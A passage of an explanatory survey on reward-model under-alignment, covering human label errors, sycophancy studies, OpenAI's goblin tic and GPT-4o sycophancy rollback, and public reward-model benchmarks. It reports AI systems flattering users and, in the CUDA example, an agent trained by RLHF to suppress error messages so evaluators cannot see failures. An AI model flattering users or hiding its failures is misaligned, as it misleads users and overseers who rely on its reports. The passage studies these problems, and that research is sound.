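Many of those human labels may be wrong and the two independently trained models right, in which case the reward model's U would be lower than 26%. Or the two models may share a bias from similar training text, in which case their agreement is no evidence of who is right. Revel and colleagues think ambiguous pairs are partly responsible for the disagreements, since their manual checks often found the two responses indistinguishable. Only new human judgements of the disputed pairs could show how many of the labels are wrong.

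A rewriting experiment gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. The researchers used a small language model to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while preserving the meaning, and looked at cases where the tags for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Sentiment was the only feature they examined that had a statistically significant effect. When the rejected response became more positive, or the chosen one less so, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 12% or 13%. The reward model therefore overrates a positive tone, but the effect is small and leaves most of the original 26% disagreement with the human labels unexplained.

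### The goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* described a style shortcut in publicly released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and became more common in later models. The habit was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other response to use the word.

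OpenAI traced this to one of the rewards it had used in training. It compared responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses that mentioned the creatures higher. The habit then spread to responses written without the Nerdy instructions, probably in part because OpenAI used model-written responses as training examples for later models.

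The published evidence does not establish whether this was under-alignment. It resembles under-alignment because the designers wanted playfulness and the reward favoured a verbal tic that often came with it, much as a reward model trained on WebGPT favours length. But the responses in the audit came from a policy that reinforcement learning was already pushing to raise the reward. If the reward favoured goblins only in the kind of text that such a policy produces, the problem was distribution shift. Scores for responses written before that training began would distinguish the two, but OpenAI did not publish any.

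OpenAI also does not say whether the "reward signal" was a model trained on human comparisons. It could equally have been a language model following a written description of the personality. In that case, under-alignment as defined here would not apply, because there would be no preference pairs and no training distribution, although the mistake would look the same to users.

Even a full set of human comparisons might not have revealed the problem with the goblins. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and raters comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one with the goblin. Each label would be correct, and the reward model could reproduce all of them, with a U of zero on individual pairs. People got tired of the goblins because they kept appearing across conversations, and a test that compares two responses at a time does not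 measure that repetition.

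## 2023 to 2026: when human judgements miss the intended objective

A reward model can match every held-out label and still be under-aligned, because the labels are only a proxy for the intended objective, r*. If labellers consistently choose a wrong answer because it sounds better, the held-out labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. A reward model that has learned the mistake will look more accurate than one that has not, and a larger test set labelled the same way will only make that result look more certain.

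To find a shared error of this kind, researchers have to compare the labels with something else, such as a fact they can look up.

### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear when they need correcting. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people and reward models favour it. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

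The reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually beat the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. (The hardest were those that Claude 2 itself thought most likely to be true.)

If people had reliably chosen the truth, developers could have improved the reward model just by collecting more labels. The researchers therefore showed each pair of replies, an explained correction and an agreeing reply, to five crowdworkers without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no stake in being told they were right. Some may have shared the misconception, and others perhaps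 couldn't tell which reply was correct.

Sharma and colleagues used a related reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 samples. These replies were therefore far more persuasive than ordinary ones, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of U. To study ordinary replies, they had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then predicted the human choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

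That analysis did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is no fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The margins below are the share of pairs in which the chosen reply agreed more strongly than the other, minus the share in which it agreed less strongly.

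| Dataset | Margin, all claims | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker on these invalid claims than on valid factual ones, which is roughly what a designer would want. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, the preference was stronger on the invalid claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply when the claim was invalid. The problem therefore depends a good deal on who labels the data and what they think their job is.

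A weak preference can still matter. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a stronger preference than the 55.7% for longer answers in WebGPT. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. The error would then belong to the fitting gap, because the labels would be right.

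### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone by telling language models to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or authoritatively. They hid those instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the outputs for errors, and asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Both columns leave out refusals.

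| Style of output | Crowdworkers found a factual error | The researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in hesitant text but only 9% in assertive text.

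The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the rise in their own column could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups on assertive text is much too large to be explained that way. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

In an earlier round of the same study, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But high agreement does not rule out this error, because people who all trust confident writing will agree with one another.

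Overall ratings had a related weakness. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to score each output from 1 to 5 using their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. In the tone experiment, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused which.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

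A careful evaluator could in principle look up a fact, but may lack the information to judge work that an AI agent does out of sight. The robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object was an early case. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) worked out the mathematics of this problem.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and may now try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the graphics card for computation. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks either explanation equally likely. With one choice of the paper's numbers, the values are:

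| What happened | True value | Value the evaluator expects from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error suppressed | −5 | −2 |
| Not attempted | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows look identical to the evaluator, who gives both −2, the average of −5 and 1. A suppressed failure therefore seems better than a visible one, although it is worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, evaluators would prefer the suppressed failure 88% of the time, compared with 27% if they could see everything.

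If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 on average and one that suppresses them earns 3.0. The evaluator believes the averages are 3.5 and 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF in such cases favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator. Held-out labels would not reveal the problem, because their labellers read the same logs.

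Making evaluators more suspicious solves only part of the problem. With these numbers, the agent stops hiding errors once evaluators think there is more than a five-in-six chance that a missing message means a hidden failure. But if installation succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should not try at all. Very suspicious evaluators then mark down an agent that did not try, and RLHF trains it to attempt the installation just to show that it is hiding nothing.

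The researchers also told the learning algorithm exactly what the evaluator believed. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, but not in the example in the table, where the comparisons still left more than one possible reward function. The tests used tiny simulated worlds and a simulated evaluator, and nobody knows a real labeller's beliefs so precisely. The results show how the error arises but don't measure how common it is.

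### Users who prefer to be told they are right

Developers also collect ratings from users, who often have a stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (the 2025 preprint of a study published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when users ask for advice about conflicts with other people.

In one experiment, 804 participants read a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. They imagined being the poster and read an AI response that either affirmed the poster's actions or did not. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up either to affirm users or not to.

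In both experiments, participants rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality. These responses also left them more convinced that they were right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first and 10% lower in the second.

A reward model trained on those quality ratings would probably learn to score affirmation higher, though Cheng and colleagues did not train one. The first experiment is better evidence of a labelling error because it had an outside verdict on who was in the wrong, whereas some participants in the second may have been in the right. Whether lower willingness to apologise counts as harm also depends on the objective, since a developer who only wants satisfied users would find nothing wrong with the ratings.

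### Choices without a stable preference

The labels in these studies all reflected something people believed or liked, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels reflect no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study that asked people the same political question months apart and found that many gave essentially random answers. People often answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

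They propose four consistency checks for preference data:

- Does a rater give the same answer to the same item later?
- Does the answer survive a change of wording?
- Does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- Does it fit the rater's answers to other items about the same value?

The researchers were able to try the first two on existing datasets. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting preferences constructed on the spot.

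One analysis of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When raters scored two versions of essentially the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that noisy choices can carry usable information on average when people construct their preferences on the spot from legitimate considerations. For example, if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry formula turns that weak preference into a score difference of about 1.1. They reject this reasoning where people have no preference to recover, and where answers depend on something the reward model should not learn, such as the order of the options.

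The second exception is more serious because systematic effects, unlike random answers, can reverse the order of two responses. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Some of that link may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets also consist of scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater whose scores on a 100-point scale drift from day to day could still make the same choice in every comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

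Passing the checks doesn't make a label right, either. A crowdworker who always believes confident writing could pass all four.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known public case involved an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trained its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

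OpenAI's offline evaluations, run on fixed datasets before release, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the model.

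The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI presents these events, the contents of the update and the test results as fact, but it is much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It also said it believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In its account, OpenAI describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without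 the thumbs signal, which would have tested that signal's effect directly.

If the early assessment is right, this case is mainly an example of the labelling gap. OpenAI used user approval as a proxy for what it wanted, although its published standard for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The A/B test supports this reading because users seemed to like the resulting model more. If the policy had merely exploited flaws in a model of user approval, they should have liked it less. The test was also a poor safeguard, because it evaluated the model partly on the kind of feedback that had helped train it.

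The other two gaps may have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report how accurately its reward signals predicted users' ratings, or how those signals behaved on the new policy's responses. The weakened primary signal also points to a mistake outside the three gaps, in which developers combine two sound reward signals in the wrong proportions.

### Testing the labels

Developers can separate the labelling gap from the fitting gap by scoring both the human labels and the reward model against the same outside standard. If the labels match the standard on 75% of pairs and the reward model matches it on 73%, most of the problem is probably in the labels. If the labels match it on 95% and the reward model on 73%, the reward model has failed to learn the labels. This comparison depends on the standard being closer to r* than the labels are.

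Expert labels are the most flexible choice, since experts can judge almost any response. In Hosking and colleagues' study, a more careful check revealed errors that most crowdworkers missed. But experts are expensive and often disagree, as they did on half of the comparisons in MultiPref. They may also have professional tastes that the intended users don't share. In the CUDA example, an expert who sees only the log would miss the same information as anyone else.

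Testing reward models on checkable facts avoids most disputes about taste. Someone can look up a misconception or test whether CUDA runs, and public benchmarks of reward models increasingly rely on answers of this kind. Sharma and colleagues still call their 266 misconceptions a proof of concept and recommend a larger set with more thorough fact-checking. The greater limit is coverage, because nobody can look up whether a reply to someone in distress was too flattering. A reward model could do very well on facts and still misjudge such replies.

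Delayed judgements would help where advice feels good at first but turns out badly. A developer could ask users to rate the same answer again a week later, or after they have acted on it. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings straight after the exchange, so they can't say whether participants would have changed their minds. But many users won't reply to a later request, and outcomes depend on much besides the answer. Users whom an AI model has convinced that they did nothing wrong may be just as pleased with it a week later. A company that updates its reward model weekly would also get the second ratings at least one update late.

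Written standards of behaviour let evaluators judge whether a response follows a rule instead of whether they like it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. But a standard covers only the cases its writers thought of, and people interpret words like "helpful" differently.

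The wording of grading instructions can introduce the error they are meant to catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small language model against grading instructions that emphasised these values, and again against instructions that played them down. Emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The effect was modest, and the values had been chosen to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

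## 2024 to 2026: public tests of reward-model accuracy

Until 2024, laboratories mostly tested a reward model on pairs they had held back from its own training data. Outsiders could not compare two laboratories' models this way, because each model had a different test. Developers of openly released models borrowed the few published test sets, such as those that came with HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pointed out that disagreement between labellers limits accuracy on those sets to between 60% and 70%, and that newer preference datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test set at all. (Several reward models in their own results average 71% to 75% across four older sets, so the limit can't be that strict everywhere.)

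To stop disagreement between labellers from limiting the score, researchers built a shared set of response pairs in which one response is worse for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a factual error. A good reward model should get every pair right. But the right answer now depends on how the researchers built the pair, which changes what the score measures.

### Pairs with a built-in difference

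RewardBench contains 2,985 of these pairs. Most of the prompts come from existing evaluation sets, and people checked the chosen and rejected responses.

| Section | Pairs | Typical chosen response | Typical rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Written by a stronger model, or highly rated | Written by a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Reads well but answers a slightly different instruction |
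| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a reference solution in maths | Code with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

RewardBench measures ranking accuracy, so random guessing scores 50%. The overall score is a weighted average of the four section scores and accuracy on the older human-labelled sets, which has half the weight of a section.

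The benchmark came out in March 2024. A later version of the paper includes reward models built on Meta's Llama 3, and its top model is ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and scores 89.0% overall. Among the seven best models, a ten-point lead on the benchmark came with almost no advantage in predicting people's recorded choices. Their overall scores range from 78.7% to 89.0%, but their scores on the older human-labelled sets range only from 71.4% to 75.3%, and the model that does best on those sets is sixth overall.

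Section averages can hide opposite faults. The reward model UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher for only 18% of dangerous requests, but scored the helpful answer higher for 94.8% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues converted into a reward model, got 93.0% and 41.6% on the same two tests. Starling-RM-34B, another reward model, got 31.3% on the part of Chat Hard in which the rejected response answers a different but closely related prompt. Random mistakes would not push a score so far below 50%, so some feature of the wrong answers must have raised their scores.

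Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *RM-Bench* against pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's, because a reward model can then pick the better response just by recognising the strong model's style. They used GPT-4o to write both responses to most of their 1,327 prompts. For factual questions, they prompted it to insert an error into a correct answer, and human annotators verified both versions. For maths and code, they sampled many answers and used reference solutions and unit tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote only the refusals, and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers.

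A correct answer and a wrong one can differ by a single word. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer a higher score than either, 4.66.

Liu and colleagues measured this bias toward style by making three versions of every response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. They call a comparison easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The last column below shows the expected score for a rule based only on style.

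| Comparison | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Always prefer the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0% | 57.5% | 100% |
| Normal | 74.7% | 67.6% | 50% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 69.4% | 0% |
| Average | 70.1% | 64.8% | 50% |

Skywork's model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 models tested at launch. On hard maths comparisons it was right only 28.4% of the time, so reversing its choices there would have made it more accurate. SOLAR, a chat model, has a milder bias in the other direction. The average alone doesn't reveal either bias or distinguish the rule in the last column from guessing.

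RM-Bench gives equal weight to the three kinds of comparison, but they may not be equally common in everyday data. If 60% of everyday pairs were easy, 30% normal and 10% hard, the Skywork model would get about 80% of them right. Its 70.1% on RM-Bench is therefore good evidence of a style bias, but not a reliable measure of how often that bias affects its judgments on everyday data.

### Crowd votes and checkable answers

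In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used new human judgements for half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots. The votes came from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. Each pair of replies has one vote. Accuracy excludes ties, so random guessing gives 50%.

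The other half uses questions with checkable answers, taken from five benchmarks in general knowledge, maths, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following. For each of 2,555 prompts, one of four language models wrote 32 responses, and the benchmark's checking method marked each one right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. They then sampled five pairs of responses per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so random guessing is again right 50% of the time.

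These errors are more natural than the ones in RM-Bench because nobody prompted the model to make them. Both responses also come from the same model, so choosing between them resembles what a reward model does in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

Scores at launch were low. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the human votes, and a panel of language models acting as judges agreed with 68.6%. On questions with checkable answers, Athene averaged 69%, scoring 79% in maths but only 59% in graduate-level science. A baseline that favours verbose answers averaged 46%, and scored 31% in programming, where the longer answer was evidently more often wrong.

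With only one vote per pair, nobody can tell how often two users would have agreed, so 66.6% could be close to the limit set by user agreement or well below it. When Frick and colleagues used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 chatbots, Athene's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the users' ranking, so many of the errors seem to cancel out across prompts. But a reward model used to train a policy has to compare responses to the same prompt, so errors on other prompts can't cancel its mistakes. Frick and colleagues also trained policies with nine of the reward models to find out which scores predicted a good result.

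### One right response in four

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wanted prompts that reward models and their developers had not seen. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in a revised version of the paper.

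| Domain | Prompts | What determines the right response | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | The most common answer among model responses, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules, then a manual check | 96.7% |
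| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | A manual check | 81.2% |

A reward model that assigns scores at random puts the right response first one time in four, so the chance score is 25%. This leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score than a two-way test does, but it also makes the same ability look worse. Suppose a reward model wins each comparison with a wrong response 90% of the time, independently of the others. The right response must win all three comparisons, and the chance of that is

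0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same right response, and if that response gets a high score, it tends to beat all three rivals. If they were independent, random scores would put the right response first only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, half the true chance score of 25%. For a reward model that gets 90% of comparisons right, the four-way score can range from 70%, if it never gets two comparisons wrong on the same prompt, to 90%, if it always gets all three wrong together. The four-option formula that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 gives 75%, since odds of 9 to 1 against one rival become 9 to 3 against three.

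In their main comparison, Malik and colleagues report that the leading models on RewardBench score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, and they present the drop as a sign that the new test is harder. For a reward model with 90% accuracy on pairs, the new format alone would account for 15 to 17 of those points under either calculation. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the new prompts are harder, though they may well be.

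Applied in reverse, the formula also converts the top model's 66.3% on precise instructions to about 86% accuracy on pairs, and its 77.6% in maths to about 91%. The model still misjudges roughly one pair in seven on precise instructions, even though a short program can check them.

Ties uses prompts with more than one right answer. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. If the gap among right answers were larger, a policy might learn to say "red" every time before it learned to stop giving wrong answers. Random scores would put two right answers above two wrong ones only one time in six, and less often with longer lists, so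 the 25% chance score does not apply to Ties. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

### One person's preferences

All four of these benchmarks either treat one response as better for everybody or use a single vote to decide which is better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular person. It started from 2,830 questions by different users about art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. An existing dataset lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote a chosen response with access to this list and a rejected response designed to avoid the points on it, so a reward model that guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

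Five annotators divided the responses between them and rated each from 1 to 5, but nobody asked the original users which response they preferred. Chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering what the user wanted, and rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of response are equally good in general and differ only in personal fit. The ratings don't quite support this, because chosen responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness in every subject.

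Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, and averaged about 75% across all three subjects. The best conventional reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, averaged about 71%. The models saw the question and the responses but nothing about the user, so they had to rely on preferences the user had in common with people in general.

Ma and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Flash the list of what the user wanted, and its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They take this as evidence that the pairs are clear and that current models fail to infer personal preferences. The result shows that the responses follow the lists, but Gemini 3 Flash had written the responses from those lists, so it isn't independent evidence that the users would agree. Giving reward models the user's earlier questions lowered their accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a predicted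 list of what the user wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original result.

Style may explain part of the scores. Simple classifiers given only function words (such as "the" and "of") or measures such as sentence length picked out the chosen responses with 61% to 65% accuracy. Several reward models did little better, though unlike the classifiers, they had not been trained on this benchmark's responses. Rewriting every response in different words changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which suggests they didn't depend on exact phrasing. But the starting accuracies in that check don't match the main results. One model starts at 62.0% in the check but averages about 68.5% in the main results.

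Ma and colleagues claim that a score on this benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. To test this, they used six reward models with a very small policy of half a billion parameters, first in best-of-16 sampling and then in reinforcement learning. A language model judged whether the outputs covered what each user wanted. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 when there are only six models.

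The result is sensitive to one model. The smallest reward model, internlm2-1.8b, had the lowest average accuracy of the six on the benchmark, about 54%, yet it produced the second-best outputs by both methods. Leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs per subject. This makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models.

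The reinforcement learning also had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one. Over-optimisation may therefore have affected the ranking as much as accuracy on familiar pairs did. The benchmark predicted the outcomes better than two earlier tests of personal preferences, which had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14, but all three were weak predictors.

### Saturation and contamination

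Parts of RewardBench stopped separating the best models within months. The top three models overall scored 96.9%, 98.3% and 99.4% in Chat, which ranges from about eleven mistakes to two on 358 pairs. Chat Hard still separated them, with scores of 76.8%, 65.8% and 65.1%.

On RewardBench 2, reward models have little room left to improve on Focus and Safety, but plenty on precise instruction following. That subset has only 160 prompts, so a score near 66% has a sampling error of almost 4 points, and a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The best average in the revised paper is 84.1%, but that table dates from July 2025 at the earliest, and newer reward models may have passed it since. The paper's introduction, written earlier, puts leading models below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% in maths, so the top scores had risen considerably by the time of the table. RM-Bench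 also remains in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on a new reward-modelling method.

The older benchmarks can still separate poor reward models from decent ones. Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 17 reward models they trained themselves. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 with those on RewardBench, 0.96 with those on RM-Bench and 0.89 with those on PPE's human votes. They chose models across a wide range of quality, which tends to make any sensible tests agree, so the correlations are much weaker evidence about whether the tests agree on the best model.

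Reward models from other developers scored less consistently across the two versions of RewardBench than those Malik and colleagues had trained. The researchers see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version. Such tuning need not involve cheating. A developer who trains 30 versions of a model and releases the one with the best RewardBench score has tuned it to the benchmark, even if the training data contained no test pairs.

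Luck alone can visibly affect a leaderboard. Suppose 100 reward models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 1,000 pairs with independent errors. The sampling error is about 1.3 points, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 83%. A leaderboard would show it three points above the average, but that lead would disappear on new pairs.

Contamination, a more direct problem, happens when test items or close copies of them get into the training data. RewardBench and RM-Bench both draw prompts from public sets such as AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack and XSTest, so a reward model trained on those prompts may have an advantage on both. Published solutions may also have been in the underlying language model's original training data. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for PPE and propose collecting fresh votes, which Chatbot Arena can do at any time. RewardBench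 2 began with unseen prompts, but later developers can train on them now that the benchmark is public. None of these papers measures how much contamination has raised any particular score.

### What the scores say about under-alignment

Under-alignment concerns pairs from the reward model's own training distribution. A public benchmark tests every reward model on the same pairs, so most of those pairs are unfamiliar to at least some of the models. A reward model trained only on Reddit summaries might judge summaries very well but fail to spot a bug in JavaScript. Its low score on JavaScript pairs would show poor transfer to new kinds of prompt rather than under-alignment.

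Malik and colleagues' own training runs show how large this effect can be. They trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, and reported the best run for each.

| Training data | Factuality | Focus | Average of all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 74.3% | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| Skywork | 62.9% | 93.7% | 66.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 88.9% | 68.2% |

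The choice of data moved the Focus score by 22 points and the Factuality score by 11 in the opposite direction. These figures do not measure how accurately either reward model ranks new pairs from its own dataset.

The labels also vary in reliability. A unit test is a better guide to whether code works than most people's opinion, so a reward model that prefers broken code has clearly made a mistake. Other labels come from language models, and a reward model may share their errors. The labels in the Tulu dataset are GPT-4o's preferences. GPT-4o also helped label the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, though the manual check limits the effect of its errors there.

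Even a perfect label covers only part of what designers want; for example, code that passes its tests may still be unreadable. In the personalised benchmark, the intended objective differs from user to user, and a reward model given no information about the user can't be expected to recover it, which explains part of the model's shortfall.

Public benchmarks are therefore best at exposing specific faults. Results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons are good evidence that many reward models overvalue elaborate style, which fits what Singhal and colleagues found on familiar data. A high overall score suggests that a reward model is accurate on the kinds of pair in the benchmark, provided contamination has not inflated the score. Overall scores do not give a value for U.

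### A direct test

To measure under-alignment directly, developers would need new pairs from the same source as the training data. The prompts should come from different users of the same kinds, and the responses from the same models in the same proportions. Developers should also remove near-copies of training prompts, keep the new pairs private, and replace them after using them to choose between many reward models.

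PPE's human votes come closest to a test of proxy under-alignment for a reward model trained on earlier Chatbot Arena votes. But each pair has only one label, so the votes can't be used to estimate the agreement ceiling.

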